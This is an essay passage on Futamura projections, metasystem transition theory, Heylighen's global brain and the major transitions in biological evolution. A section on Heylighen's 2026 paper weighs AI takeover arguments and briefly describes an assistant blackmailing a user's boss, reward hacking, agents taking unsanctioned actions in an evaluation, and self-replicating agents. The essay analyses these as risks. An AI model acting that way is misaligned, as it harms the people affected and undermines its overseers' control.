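If specialising the specialiser is useful, it seems natural to do it again. The third projection gives cogen(p) = spec(spec, p) for any program p. Putting spec itself in place of p gives

cogen(spec) = spec(spec, spec) = cogen

The compiler generator produces an exact copy of itself. In *Is There a Fourth Futamura Projection?*, Glück (2009) argues for calling this the fourth projection. Repeating the step a fifth or sixth time with the same specialiser gives the same program again.

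Making the copy can be faster than making the original, because cogen avoids running a specialiser on top of another specialiser. Glück cites a speedup factor of 8.3 for one specialiser and 1.6 for Mix. But the copy itself runs no faster than the program that made it. The ability to reproduce is also no sign of quality, since every compiler generator made by the third projection has it, including one made from a trivial specialiser that simplifies nothing.

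Glück found that the series can continue if somebody supplies a better specialiser. Suppose cogen came from an old specialiser, spec₀, and a programmer writes an improved one, spec₁. Applying cogen to spec₁ gives a new compiler generator. Applying that generator to spec₁ gives another, and a third application gives the one that spec₁ would have produced by specialising itself. A fourth application changes nothing. The quality of the result depends only on the last three specialisers used, so advantages from earlier rounds don't accumulate. In a talk called *Bootstrapping compiler generators from partial evaluators*, Glück reported that the three-step method was faster in practice and gave the same compiler generator that two other researchers had obtained by self-application two decades earlier.

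The process stops improving because a specialiser has to preserve what the program computes, so it can remove only unnecessary work. (Turchin allowed one exception, that a supercompiled program may give an answer for some inputs on which the original gives none.) A perfect specialiser would remove all the overhead of interpretation, leaving none for another round to remove.

Turchin had reason to expect more from additional levels. In the 1993 paper he rewrote the two functions Fa and Fb so that each collected its output in a separate variable. Direct supercompilation then failed to merge the two passes and returned the same algorithm. He inserted an interpreter between the supercompiler and the program, giving the chain

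supercompiler > interpreter > program > data

This time the method did merge the passes. The interpreter worked with whole histories of the computation, so the supercompiler could simplify those histories as well as the program's current state. Turchin suggested that more interpreters might improve the results further, but he had done the derivations by hand and said this would be hard to check that way.

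The same paper calls repeated metasystem transitions the essence of evolution and says a machine must be able to make them to be intelligent. The Futamura projections meet that condition in a small way, since a computer adds one level after another by a fixed procedure. The procedure then reaches a program that only copies itself, so a new level of control need not start a runaway process, even when that level can act on the system that produced it.

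This does not rule out a runaway in recursively self-improving AI systems, because they can change what they compute. They could adopt a better method, as Turchin did when he added the interpreter. Glück's series would keep producing new compiler generators if a machine could keep writing better specialisers, but the projections do not make it write them.

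## Heylighen's global brain, 1995–2026

A program can move up through several levels of control because programmers supply them. Nobody designs a society this way, so a theory of humanity's next transition has to explain how control could form among people who never planned it. Francis Heylighen has worked on that problem since 1990, when he joined Turchin and Joslyn in the Principia Cybernetica Project.

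Turchin and Joslyn had founded the project a year earlier. Heylighen explains in *Foundations and Methodology for an Evolutionary World View* that its aim was to build an integrated philosophy from evolution, self-organisation, systems theory and cybernetics. The three men wrote it as a website of short linked pages, which they kept revising and invited others to comment on. In Principia Cybernetica's *Metasystem Transition Theory* they call their method bootstrapping, because the way they express the theory affects its content. They planned to retell history since the Big Bang as a series of metasystem transitions and then extrapolate it.

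### Limits that can change

In 1995 the journal *World Futures* published an issue of papers on the theory of metasystem transitions. Principia Cybernetica's *Special Issue on "The Quantum of Evolution"* acknowledges that several basic questions were still open, and that Heylighen defines a metasystem transition somewhat differently from Turchin, who required a new system that controls several older ones.

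Heylighen's definition uses two terms from cybernetics, variety and constraint. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) illustrate them with berries whose colour and size go together. Suppose a berry can be green or red, and small or large. That allows four combinations, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits of variety. If all the green berries are small and all the red ones large, only two combinations remain, or 1 bit. The constraint is the missing bit, and it lets a person who sees a berry's colour know its size.

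In *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen*, an annotated list of his papers, Heylighen defines a system as a constraint on variety and metasystems as "constrained variations of constrained variety". Pavlov's dog illustrates the second definition. The dog either hears a whistle or does not, and either salivates or does not, which gives four combinations. A fixed reflex would allow only two of them. Learning can change which two, but not arbitrarily, since the dog connects the whistle with food only if they usually come together. The reflex is the constraint on variety, learning varies that constraint, and the dog's experience limits how it can vary.

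This removes the problem the sea slug posed for Turchin, whose theory required a separate controller even for simple learning. Heylighen uses "control" only for a constraint that a separate system imposes, so the slug can make the transition without a controller. His definition also excludes the four eggs in two boxes that satisfied Joslyn's formula, because nothing varies their arrangement.

Heylighen also revised Turchin's law of branching growth, in which control came first and growth second, by arguing that each promotes the other. Principia Cybernetica Web explains that having more kinds of subsystem makes a controller more important, and a better controller makes it useful to have more kinds. American traffic fits this version better, since cars multiplied both before and after the first traffic lights.

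The new definition is easier to satisfy, and Heylighen lists eleven transitions where Turchin listed six. Heylighen's list begins with mechanical motion, long before life, and includes sexual reproduction. Principia Cybernetica Web treats the species as the metasystem in sexual reproduction, because a sexual organism never copies itself exactly and only the gene pool lasts. But a species has no part that monitors and steers it. Heylighen therefore applies Turchin's term to some transitions that lack the control that made Turchin's concept distinctive.

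Heylighen also gave up the idea that a metasystem transition is a sudden jump. The special issue's editors, Heylighen among them, call it a "quantum of evolution", a discrete leap to a higher level, but in his own paper for the issue he describes transitions as phases of faster change in a continuous growth of variety. If that is right, the comparison with freezing water fails, because at 0 °C water changes state, not just its rate of cooling.

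### Shared ditches and free riders

Heylighen still had to explain why separate individuals would accept a common constraint, since shared benefit is not enough. For example, ten farmers might share an irrigation ditch. A day's work on the ditch takes 1 unit of effort from a farmer and adds 3 units to the harvest, spread equally over all ten farms. If everyone works, each farmer gains 10 × 3/10 − 1 = 2. A farmer who stays at home while the other nine work gains 9 × 3/10 = 2.7. Every farmer has the same reason to stay at home, but if they all do, they gain nothing.

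This is the free-rider problem, and biologists see a version of it wherever selection favours a part at the expense of the whole. In two 1992 papers, Heylighen reviewed the standard solutions, such as helping relatives and returning favours, and found them too limited or too unstable to explain human cooperation. He proposed that ideas and customs explain much of it. They spread faster than genes, and a group whose members press one another to conform can protect a cooperative custom against cheats.

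He took this further with the American psychologist Donald Campbell in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995). They define social control broadly, as any constraint that makes people act more for the group's benefit than they otherwise would, and compare four kinds: people watching one another, inner restraint, law, and markets. They conclude that society is only weakly integrated because humans go on competing with the people they cooperate with, and that the path to integration at the world level will be long and difficult.

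In later papers Heylighen described how control might grow out of the setting in which people already meet. He uses the term "mediator" for whatever coordinates their actions and reduces conflict between them. A simple example is an unplanned footpath across a field. Walkers follow it because the trodden ground is easier, which keeps the path open and spares the crop. People who benefit from a mediator have a reason to maintain and improve it, and over time it may acquire rules that bind them.

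The ditch needs a stronger mediator than the path does. If the farmers add a gate that waters only the fields of those who worked, anyone who stays at home gets nothing, so working becomes the better choice. But somebody has to keep the gate. Each farmer would rather the others paid the keeper, and the keeper can favour his friends. A mediator solves the original problem by creating a position of power, and the theory doesn't guarantee that whoever holds it will serve the people under them.

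### Ant trails and Wikipedia

Mediators often work through the traces that actions leave behind. In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" for the way termites build. One termite's work changes the nest, and the change prompts the next termite to act, so they need no plan or direct contact.

Ants find short routes in a similar way. Suppose a one-minute trail and a two-minute trail lead to the same food. In ten minutes, an ant on the short trail can lay ten scent marks, while an ant on the long one lays five. More ants then follow the stronger scent and add to it. Heylighen describes such a network of trails as an external memory that every member of the colony can read and write. He also warns that if ants never strayed from the existing trails, the colony would starve when the food at the end of them ran out.

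Wikipedia is his favourite human example. A reader who notices a wrong date can correct it, and everyone else then starts from the corrected page. A link to a missing article appears in red, which invites someone to write it. Contributors can build an encyclopaedia without meeting or having a manager assign the work. Free riding also does far less harm than at the ditch, because people who only read an article do not use it up.

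Stigmergy runs into difficulty when contributors want incompatible things. Two editors who disagree about a border or a politician can go on deleting each other's work indefinitely, since each deletion is a trace that prompts the next. Wikipedia therefore limits editors to three reverts per page in 24 hours and lets administrators block an editor or lock an article. Stigmergy explains much of how people write the encyclopaedia, but not how they settle disputes, which is the larger part of the problem for a society.

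### A web that learns

Heylighen applied these ideas to the whole planet. In Principia Cybernetica's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000), he describes society as a superorganism with a metabolism, in which industry turns ores, water and oil into goods and finally waste. People, computers and the links between them form the superorganism's nervous system, which he calls the global brain. Vidal (2021) calls the concept "almost synonymous" with the noosphere, but Heylighen, unlike Teilhard, proposed algorithms for it.

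In the brain, a connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active in close succession. Heylighen and Bollen applied a similar rule to the web. If the same user opens two pages within a short time, the link between them gains weight, and if there is no link, the system creates one. Links that hardly anyone uses eventually disappear from the page.

A program can then search the web by spreading activation. Suppose a user is interested in bees and in navigation, and both pages start with an activation of 1. The bees page links to honey with a weight of 0.6 and to the waggle dance with 0.4, and the navigation page links to the waggle dance with 0.5. Honey receives 0.6 and the waggle dance receives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The program recommends the waggle dance, which bees use to tell each other where food is, although the user never typed "dance" and honey has the strongest single link.

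Bollen and Heylighen tried the learning rule in the 1990s on a small web of 150 pages, each headed by a common English noun. The links were random at first, and visitors chose the word that seemed most closely related to the one on the page. When a visitor went from page A to page B, the rule strengthened that link and, to a lesser degree, the link from B to A. If the visitor went on to page C, the rule also strengthened a direct link from A to C. The page for "knowledge" linked at first to words like "trade" and "face". After a few thousand choices, its strongest links included "education", "experience" and "research".

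The web had learned associations that its visitors already knew and were trying to supply. People browsing for their own purposes also click on alarming headlines or on whatever link is at the top. The experiment did not test whether a learning web would help a community solve a problem that its members could not solve before, the ability Heylighen calls collective intelligence.

In the 2010s Heylighen and his colleagues replaced activation with what they called challenges, meaning any problem or opportunity that gives somebody a reason to act. Each person deals with as much of a challenge as they can and passes on the rest. A man with an odd rash might show it to a neighbour, who recognises a tick bite and sends him to a doctor, who prescribes an antibiotic. If he is cured, he will go to the neighbour sooner next time. The group turned this process, challenge propagation, into a mathematical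 model and a computer simulation. The designers of any such simulation choose the agents' goals and define success, so a good result would show that the mechanism can work under their rules, but not whether the internet works the same way.

Neither the word experiment nor a simulation of this kind tests the claim that a planetary superorganism is forming. The political scientist David Ronfeldt, in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, finds the whole approach "too organismic". He thinks Heylighen would learn more by studying forms of organisation than by looking for the social equivalent of each organ. The objection has some force, because nobody can tell from the internet's resemblance to nerves whether a committee, a market or a monopoly will run it.

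### "Return to Eden?"

In his 2013 paper "Return to Eden?", Heylighen uses the idea of the global brain to answer people who expect a single superintelligent machine. He agrees that technology will bring about an explosion of intelligence, but expects that intelligence to be distributed over all people and their artefacts. The paper's abstract appears in P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*.

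Heylighen argues, here and elsewhere, that an intelligent system needs knowledge of the world and gets new knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. The people, instruments and machines that can do this are spread over the Earth, as is most of the knowledge that nobody has written down, and the internet connects them. In his view, an isolated computer would soon run out of things to learn. The network can use whatever that computer works out and combine it with knowledge from all its other sources.

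Heylighen described this network as having practical versions of four divine attributes. It would know everything needed to solve our problems, be available everywhere, supply any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. He thought this likely within a few decades. He also listed four dangers along the way: failures that cascade through a highly connected system, "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, the loss of human abilities through a passive life, and a backlash against rapid change. A "global immune system" might contain them. He added that nobody can predict the precise effect of such disturbances, which is hard to reconcile with his confidence in a forecast of a few decades.

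The argument about knowledge is sound for isolated machines, but an AI system with an internet connection can read the same sensors and send messages to the same people, and whoever runs it can pay them to carry out experiments. Such a system can draw on the whole world and still serve one owner. Benevolence doesn't follow from the other attributes either. In the FAQ, Heylighen compares the global brain to a market, which satisfies what the public wants, but a hungry person with no money creates no market demand.

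He also assumed that people would always improve the result. In the FAQ's words, "something plus brain will be always greater than just something". In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pooled 106 experiments and found that humans and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the human was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. People may overrule a machine that is right. Heylighen's formula holds only if the team knows when to rely on each member, which becomes harder to arrange as the machines improve.

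### Surveillance, ownership and staying out

Heylighen raised the political objections himself in the FAQ. He took privacy seriously because a web that learns from its users has to observe them. He answered that the algorithms need only total frequencies, such as how many visitors to one page also visit another. A standard could hide users' identities, and personal profiles would stay on the user's own computer.

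Replacing names with labels proved to be weak protection. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Keeping profiles on users' own computers would have prevented much of that. Anonymity conflicts more deeply with Heylighen's own theory of cooperation. A system that recommends pages can work with anonymous totals, but one that restrains free riders has to identify them. Heylighen and Campbell name mutual monitoring as one of the main means of social control, so the more the global brain governs as well as advises, the less anonymous its members can be.

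In the FAQ, Heylighen saw that millions of web servers would struggle to agree on a common standard for learning links. A company could avoid the problem with one huge central database of browsing behaviour, like the one Google already kept. He expected this to be only a short-term solution because it fitted poorly with a distributed, self-organising network, but twenty-six years later a few companies still hold most such data. His broader answer to concerns about ownership was that the same technical rules would bind everyone, so governments and corporations would lose power over users. The rules for exchanging pages have stayed open to all, but companies can still own the records of who read them.

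Heylighen answered the fear of lost freedom by comparing common rules to the traffic code. Drivers give up the choice of which side to drive on, and in return they can go almost anywhere. The global brain would only give advice, which people could ignore, and those who wished to live outside it could do so if they harmed nobody. He also denied that popular links would drown out minorities, because each community would shape its own pages. His examples of minorities that could find each other included researchers in quantum gravity and followers of Heaven's Gate, a cult whose members had killed themselves together in 1997. The second example weakens his case, since a system that connects believers can also spread what he called psychological parasites.

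The freedom to stay out is more limited than it sounds. In the same FAQ, Heylighen predicts that people outside the global brain will have to join to avoid being left behind, and that its benefits will be very hard to resist. He suggested a supranational body to represent all users, and named the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards, as the nearest existing model. Drivers who dislike the traffic code can at least vote for a government that will change it, but users do not elect the Consortium, whose members are organisations, many of them companies.

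His last assurance was that the network would cease to exist if people stopped using it. But one person who leaves loses a great deal and makes no difference to the network, so a mass departure would face the free-rider problem again. Principia Cybernetica Web claims that a metasystem transition brings more control together with more freedom for "the system", but it does not specify whose freedom grows. It describes two extremes. In an isolated gas, the molecules move at random while temperature and pressure stay fixed, and in a machine, the structure fully determines how the parts move. The theory allows a global society to fall anywhere between these extremes.

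### Values without a drive

By 2026 many people feared that AI would escape human control. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper from August of that year, Heylighen (2026) argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no reason to try to escape.

Heylighen begins with living things, which must keep rebuilding themselves from food and energy or die. Natural selection has therefore given animals internal substitutes for selection, which he calls vicarious selectors, after Campbell. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. More advanced selectors look further ahead, as when someone sees a thorn bush and walks round it. Because organisms competed for resources, many also evolved an urge to dominate their rivals, and he traces coups and wars to this urge.

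A language model has no such history. It produces text for others and takes its goals from them. If the power fails, it stops and does nothing to restore it. Developers and customers keep useful systems, so selection favours models that please people. Heylighen thinks the more likely danger is that they please people too much. He cites cases in which chatbots encouraged users' delusions or suicidal thoughts.

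He also concludes that these models cannot suffer, because they have no life that an event could help or threaten. This is stricter than his view in 2000, when the FAQ defined feelings as a goal-seeking system's reactions to whatever helps or hinders its goals. He therefore expected the global brain to have feelings, and an AI agent with a task would also have met that definition.

Next he disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Heylighen replies that a language model learns its facts and its values from the same human texts. It writes by choosing likely continuations, and after "Killing innocent people is" the likely words are "morally wrong", not "a type of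 motor sport". If asked to design a paperclip factory, it would look for plausible steps, and he says there is zero chance that it would propose human flesh as a raw material.

His central argument concerns search. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and he counts about 60 turns in a game, which gives

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. For a 500-word answer chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number is

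10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰

No physical computer could examine them all. Organisms and language models cope because their values limit what they consider to the little that is relevant. A machine that judged every step only by its effect on paperclip production would have no such limit. If it tried to remove every possible obstacle, it would have to deal with hurricanes, software bugs and nesting birds, and its remedies would interact. Replacing wood with metal, for example, stops termites but allows rust. Heylighen considers it "astronomically unlikely" that such a machine could gain the power to exterminate humanity.

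He argues that machines that redesign themselves will also face this limit. Better code makes a program faster but gives it no new information about the world. Models have already been trained on most of what humans have written, and more computing cannot make markets or individual people predictable when the data needed to predict them do not exist. He points to early results in which AI agents did worse than humans on open-ended research. He therefore expects self-improvement to bring diminishing returns, and thinks a global brain is more likely, in which humans and AI make up for each other's weaknesses.

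### Rules of thumb

The large numbers are correct, but they show only that no agent can find the best of all possible plans, and a harmful agent needs only one that is good enough. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since 1997 without examining 4 × 10⁸⁸ games, because they discard most lines early and estimate the value of the rest. Heylighen describes such rules of thumb himself. His conclusion also requires the premise that an agent can reach power, or remove the people in its way, only through exhaustive search. Human history refutes that premise. No dictator has listed every possible obstacle, and conspirators planning a coup concentrate on the likely ones, such as the garrison and the radio station.

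Heylighen could say that dictators have an evolved desire for power and that AI does not. That may be true, but the argument would then depend on motives, and the impossibility of exhaustive search would add nothing to it.

Heylighen's account of motives has a gap, because a system can take a harmful step without any drive to do so if the step serves a task that somebody has set. In his own example, an assistant trying to save its user's job might look for incriminating facts about the boss and use them for blackmail. He also describes reward hacking, in which a system trained by reward finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Training meant to select for usefulness selects for whatever the trainers measure, which can be something different. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action during an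 OpenAI evaluation. This counts against Heylighen's claim that commonsense norms guide a model's choice of intermediate goals.

The norms in human writing are also less uniform than Heylighen supposes. He thinks it highly unlikely that the training texts include plans for murder or theft, but crime novels, court records and military histories contain many. Most of the writers disapprove of murder, but a model trained on these texts learns how people commit it, and a prompt or a reward can make that knowledge relevant.

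Diminishing returns also prove less than Heylighen's argument requires, because shrinking gains can still add up without limit. If the first improvement adds 1/2 to a system's ability, and later ones add 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 1. But if they add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any limit. Only measurement can show which series better describes real systems. A system can also do serious damage with the abilities it already has, even if it never improves itself.

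The best defence of Heylighen drops the claim about uncomputable search and keeps two others. The first is that an agent can break a rule to finish a task without wanting power. Such an agent has no interest in surviving once the task is over, so its developers can stop it, find the fault and retrain it, which they could not do if it had seized power. The second is that long plans in the real world are fragile. If a plan has 500 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, and one failure ruins it, its chance of success is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. A takeover would require many such steps, and people and perhaps other AI systems would resist it.

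This is a reasonable case against expecting present chatbots to cause extinction. It is weaker for agents that run for days, because the calculation leaves out their ability to notice a failed step and try another. It also depends on developers discovering the fault in time and being willing to switch off a profitable system. The reply therefore supports close supervision of AI agents more than it supports Heylighen's dismissal of the danger.

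He makes an exception for agents that could copy themselves with variations. Selection would favour those that spread best, whether or not they were useful to anyone, and they might come to compete with humans for electricity, so he advises against giving agents the power to replicate. The same reasoning applies to his own alternative, the global superorganism. On his account, anything that needs a flow of resources to maintain itself acquires a drive to survive, but only if selection has acted on it. The superorganism has such a flow, by his description, but it has no rivals or offspring, so selection between planets cannot have given it a will. The companies and states inside it do have rivals, and they use AI to outcompete each other, which a model can help them do even if it has no ambitions of its own.

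## Major transitions in evolutionary biology

Unlike Heylighen's planetary superorganism, cells and beehives have rivals and offspring, and biologists explain their origin by natural selection alone, without assuming a tendency in matter or a goal. The British biologist John Maynard Smith and his Hungarian colleague Eörs Szathmáry set out that explanation in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They asked why units that could reproduce by themselves became parts of something larger, when selection should favour any part that leaves more copies of itself than its neighbours do.

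### Eight transitions, then seven

The 1995 list had eight transitions, in order: self-copying molecules in compartments, chromosomes, the genetic code, complex cells, sex, many-celled organisms, animal colonies and human societies. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, reduced it to seven. He merged compartments and chromosomes into the origin of cells. He dropped sex because a mating pair does not become part of a larger unit or give rise to further pairs. He added plastids, the cell structures where plants and algae carry out photosynthesis.

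| Transition (2015 list) | What reproduces as a unit afterwards | What changed in inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | A compartment with its genes | Genes on one chromosome replicate together |
| Genetic code and bacterial cells | A cell whose genes and proteins need each other | Genes specify proteins through a code |
| Complex (eukaryotic) cells | A host cell with the former bacteria inside it | One cell holds two sets of genes |
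| Plastids | A complex cell with a photosynthetic partner | The partner's genes come in, and some move to the nucleus |
| Plants, animals and fungi | A body of many cells | Cells pass on their type when they divide |
| Insect colonies and similar societies | A colony, through its breeding members | Signals and social learning |
| Human societies with language | Disputed | Language |

The complex cells of animals, plants and fungi, which keep their DNA in a nucleus, began when a bacterium came to live inside an archaeon, a microbe from a separate branch of life. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy, and neither partner can now reproduce without the other. Szathmáry reports that biologists still dispute whether the host could already engulf its food when the bacterium moved in, and that the origin of these cells is less clear than it was twenty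 years earlier.

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) count a cooperative group as having made a major transition only if it meets two conditions. Its members must be able to reproduce only as parts of the group, and they must have so little conflict that the group acts like one organism. Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants meet both conditions. Cellular slime moulds meet neither, since their cells can live apart for many generations and gather into a single body only when conditions are harsh. Stingless *Melipona* bees depend on each other but still have serious conflicts. Social aphids have little conflict, but their breeding females can manage without the soldiers.

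### Relatives and unlike partners

In 1997 the American biologist David Queller distinguished fraternal transitions, in which relatives stay together, from egalitarian ones, in which unlike partners combine. The cells of a body are relatives, so selection can favour a skin cell that leaves no descendants outside the body, because the eggs or sperm carry the same genes. The microbes that combined to form the complex cell were unlike partners, as are the fungus and the alga in a lichen. Neither the fungus nor the alga can pass on the other's genes, so both have to keep reproducing.

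According to Szathmáry, the main remedy for conflict is therefore kinship among relatives and fairness in reproduction between partners of different kinds. Relatives gain at first from size and specialise later, whereas partners of different kinds can bring different abilities from the start, as when bacteria feed a marine flatworm that has no gut.

### When parts wreck the whole

The bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has studied for decades, shows how cooperation among cells can break down. In a still tube of broth, some mutants make a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making the glue slows a cell's growth, so a cell that stops making it grows faster and still gets the oxygen. Such cells eventually become so common that the mat breaks up and sinks.

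Animals have the same problem with cancer. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026), a paper mainly about humans and AI, describes tumours that have spread beyond the animals in which they began. The facial cancer of Tasmanian devils passes from one animal to another, and its cells now evolve as a separate lineage.

George Price, an American who worked in London, published an equation in 1970 that makes it possible to weigh selection within groups against selection between them. He extended it to groups two years later. Let pₖ be the share of cooperators in group k, Wₖ the average number of offspring per member of that group, and W the average over the whole population. For groups of equal size, the overall share of cooperators changes by

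Δp = Cov(Wₖ, pₖ)/W + E(Wₖ Δpₖ)/W

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if groups with more cooperators also have more offspring. E is the average over groups, and Δpₖ is the change inside group k. The Cov term measures selection between groups and, if offspring resemble their parents, the E term measures selection within them.

Suppose there are two groups of ten, one with eight cooperators and one with two. Each individual has 5 offspring plus 10 times its group's share of cooperators, minus 1 if it cooperates.

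| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cooperators before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Offspring of each cooperator | 12 | 6 | |
| Offspring of each other member | 13 | 7 | |
| All offspring | 122 | 68 | 190 |
| Cooperators among them | 96 | 12 | 108 |
| Share of cooperators after | 0.787 | 0.176 | 0.568 |

Cooperators lose ground in both groups and gain ground overall, because the group with more of them grows faster. The groups average 12.2 and 6.8 offspring per member, and the population averages 9.5. The terms are

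- between groups: [(2.7 × 0.3) + (−2.7 × −0.3)] / 2 / 9.5 = 0.81/9.5 ≈ +0.085
- within groups: [12.2 × (−0.0131) + 6.8 × (−0.0235)] / 2 / 9.5 = −0.16/9.5 ≈ −0.017

They add up to the rise of 0.068. The share of cooperators keeps rising only while the groups differ. If all 190 offspring mixed and formed new groups, each with a share of 0.568, the between-group term would be zero and the share would fall to 0.544 in the next generation.

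West and colleagues prefer to explain cooperation through kinship. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping when rB − C > 0, where B is the benefit to others, C the cost to the helper and r the relatedness between them. In this example, each cooperator adds one offspring to each of the ten members, itself included, so B is 10 and C is 1. For a benefit that the whole group shares, r is the fraction of the variation in cooperation that lies between groups, which is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. So rB − C is 2.6, and selection favours cooperation here too. Szathmáry accepts that one can always construct such an account afterwards, but argues that it adds no information and cannot replace a model in which groups themselves reproduce and die out.

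His objection matters because the example counts only individual offspring. A completed transition also needs groups that produce new groups. Szathmáry's own model of early cells, nearly thirty years old by 2015, has this feature. Each cell needs two kinds of gene to grow, and one kind copies itself faster than the other. When a cell divides, its genes are split at random between the daughters. Daughters that get a balanced set grow and divide sooner, which corrects the shift towards the faster-copying gene.

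### Four ways to keep the parts in line

A single-cell stage changes the result most. Suppose one group of ten descends from a single cooperator and the other from a single non-cooperator. Neither group is mixed, so there is no selection within groups. The cooperators have 14 offspring each and the others have 5, so the share of cooperators rises from 0.5 to 140/190, or 0.737. Evidence from nature fits this result. West and colleagues found that cells became permanently dependent on a many-celled body only in lineages where daughter cells stay together after division. Slime moulds form groups from separate cells, which are often close relatives but have never lost their independence.

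Fair inheritance keeps genes from competing inside a cell. Genes on one chromosome replicate together, so none can copy itself more often than the others. In sexual species, the division that makes eggs and sperm normally gives both copies of a gene an even chance of being passed on. Some genes get more than an even chance. For example, certain male mice carry a stretch of chromosome that passes to 90 per cent or more of their offspring because it harms the sperm that lack it.

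Policing targets members that try to reproduce on their own. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which would develop into males, but other workers eat nearly all of them. Legumes give more food to the root bacteria that supply them with more nitrogen. But West and colleagues conclude that such policing played a fairly small part at many key points in the transitions. The legume example supports this view, since the plants and bacteria can still live apart.

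Division of labour makes it harder for a cell to leave the group, but specialising must first be advantageous. For example, two cells might have two tasks, where a cell that gives a share x of its effort to a task achieves x². If both cells split their effort evenly, together they achieve 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 of each task, while two specialists achieve 1 of each. If the result is √x instead, the generalists achieve about 1.41 of each task and do better than the specialists. Where specialisation is advantageous, it can go so far that a cell can no longer live alone and so gains nothing by leaving.

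### Snowflakes in a test tube

Biologists can watch the beginning of a transition in the laboratory. In 2012 William Ratcliff, Michael Travisano and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported an experiment with ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast. Each day they grew the yeast in 10 millilitres of shaken broth, let the tubes stand for 45 minutes, and transferred only the lowest tenth of a millilitre to fresh broth. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so the procedure favoured yeast that stuck together.

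Within 60 days, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. Their cells stayed attached after dividing, so the cells in each cluster were related. The clusters reproduced when branches broke off and grew into new clusters, so their size and shape could evolve. Ratcliff's group kept working with descendants of these yeasts, and by 2023 it had put five populations that could not use oxygen through 600 daily rounds, about 3,000 generations. By then the clusters were visible to the naked eye and about 20,000 times larger than the early snowflakes.

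Yeast may have had a head start because it descends from many-celled fungi, and the researchers themselves selected for clumping. In another experiment, published in 2019, Ratcliff and other colleagues used a single-celled green alga, with a predator as the source of selection. Many-celled forms evolved within about 750 generations in two of the five populations under this pressure.

A single cell from a snowflake can still grow into a new one, so the cells barely depend on each other. The experiments explain how groups form more convincingly than how members lose their independence. Rainey's bacteria suggest a possible next step. The cells that make no glue damage the mat, but they can also leave it and found new ones. Rainey argues that, under the right conditions, such cheats can become the group's equivalent of eggs and sperm.

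### Does the list belong together?

McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, begin with the Great Chain of Being, the ancient ranking of creatures from lowest to highest. They ask what property could rise all along an updated chain, so that reptiles would score above fish and below mammals. They call whatever links the steps "theoretical unity" and complain that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of major transitions has none. The list includes different sorts of event, such as separate units joining to form a many-celled body and the genetic code providing a new way of using stored information. The philosophers Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell add, according to *Time for a revision?*, that this mixture encourages people to see evolution as a ladder.

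Szathmáry replies that the theory was always meant to have two dimensions, joining and inheritance. The two are connected because a body can have specialised tissues only if liver cells, for example, give rise to liver cells, which requires a form of inheritance inside the body. Okasha (2022) acknowledges this link in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, a philosophical review with the same title as the 1995 book, but he would still keep only the joinings, which leaves out the genetic code, sex and language. He thinks the events on a shorter list are more likely to be alike and explainable by one theory.

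Okasha's argument is stronger. Szathmáry shows that a new kind of inheritance can help units join together, but not that acquiring it is the same as joining. The distinction matters most for language, which transformed what people could pass on but didn't stop anyone from having children outside the group.

### Whether human society qualifies

Szathmáry says that human groups, the last item on his list, change their membership too quickly to count as a transition in a purely biological sense. He still includes them because people cooperate far beyond their kin and negotiate who does what, and because grandmothers form a class of members who no longer breed but help raise the young. Language also lets culture accumulate. Groups with successful customs grow or attract imitators, so selection can act on customs even when people move between groups.

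Others go further. Stewart (2020), in *Towards a general theory of the major cooperative evolutionary transitions*, counts complex modern societies alongside complex cells and many-celled organisms. ProSocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection* claims that our ancestors became the primate equivalent of a single organism. It argues that early humans suppressed differences in reproductive success within their groups, which left competition between groups as the main evolutionary force. Even if that is right, it satisfies only one of West and colleagues' two conditions, and they judge that humans meet neither.

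*Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality* (McShea 2023) compares societies with the established major transitions. A cell belongs to one organ in one body, whereas a person may belong to a family, a tennis club and a profession with overlapping memberships, so it is unclear which of these groups natural selection would act on. Societies also mostly persist or grow rather than reproduce, and McShea expects complex adaptations only in units that reproduce. People can change roles, as when a baker retrains as a nurse, whereas a nerve cell cannot become a muscle cell. Finally, parts tend to become simpler inside a new individual. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands, and McShea sees little evidence of a similar loss in people.

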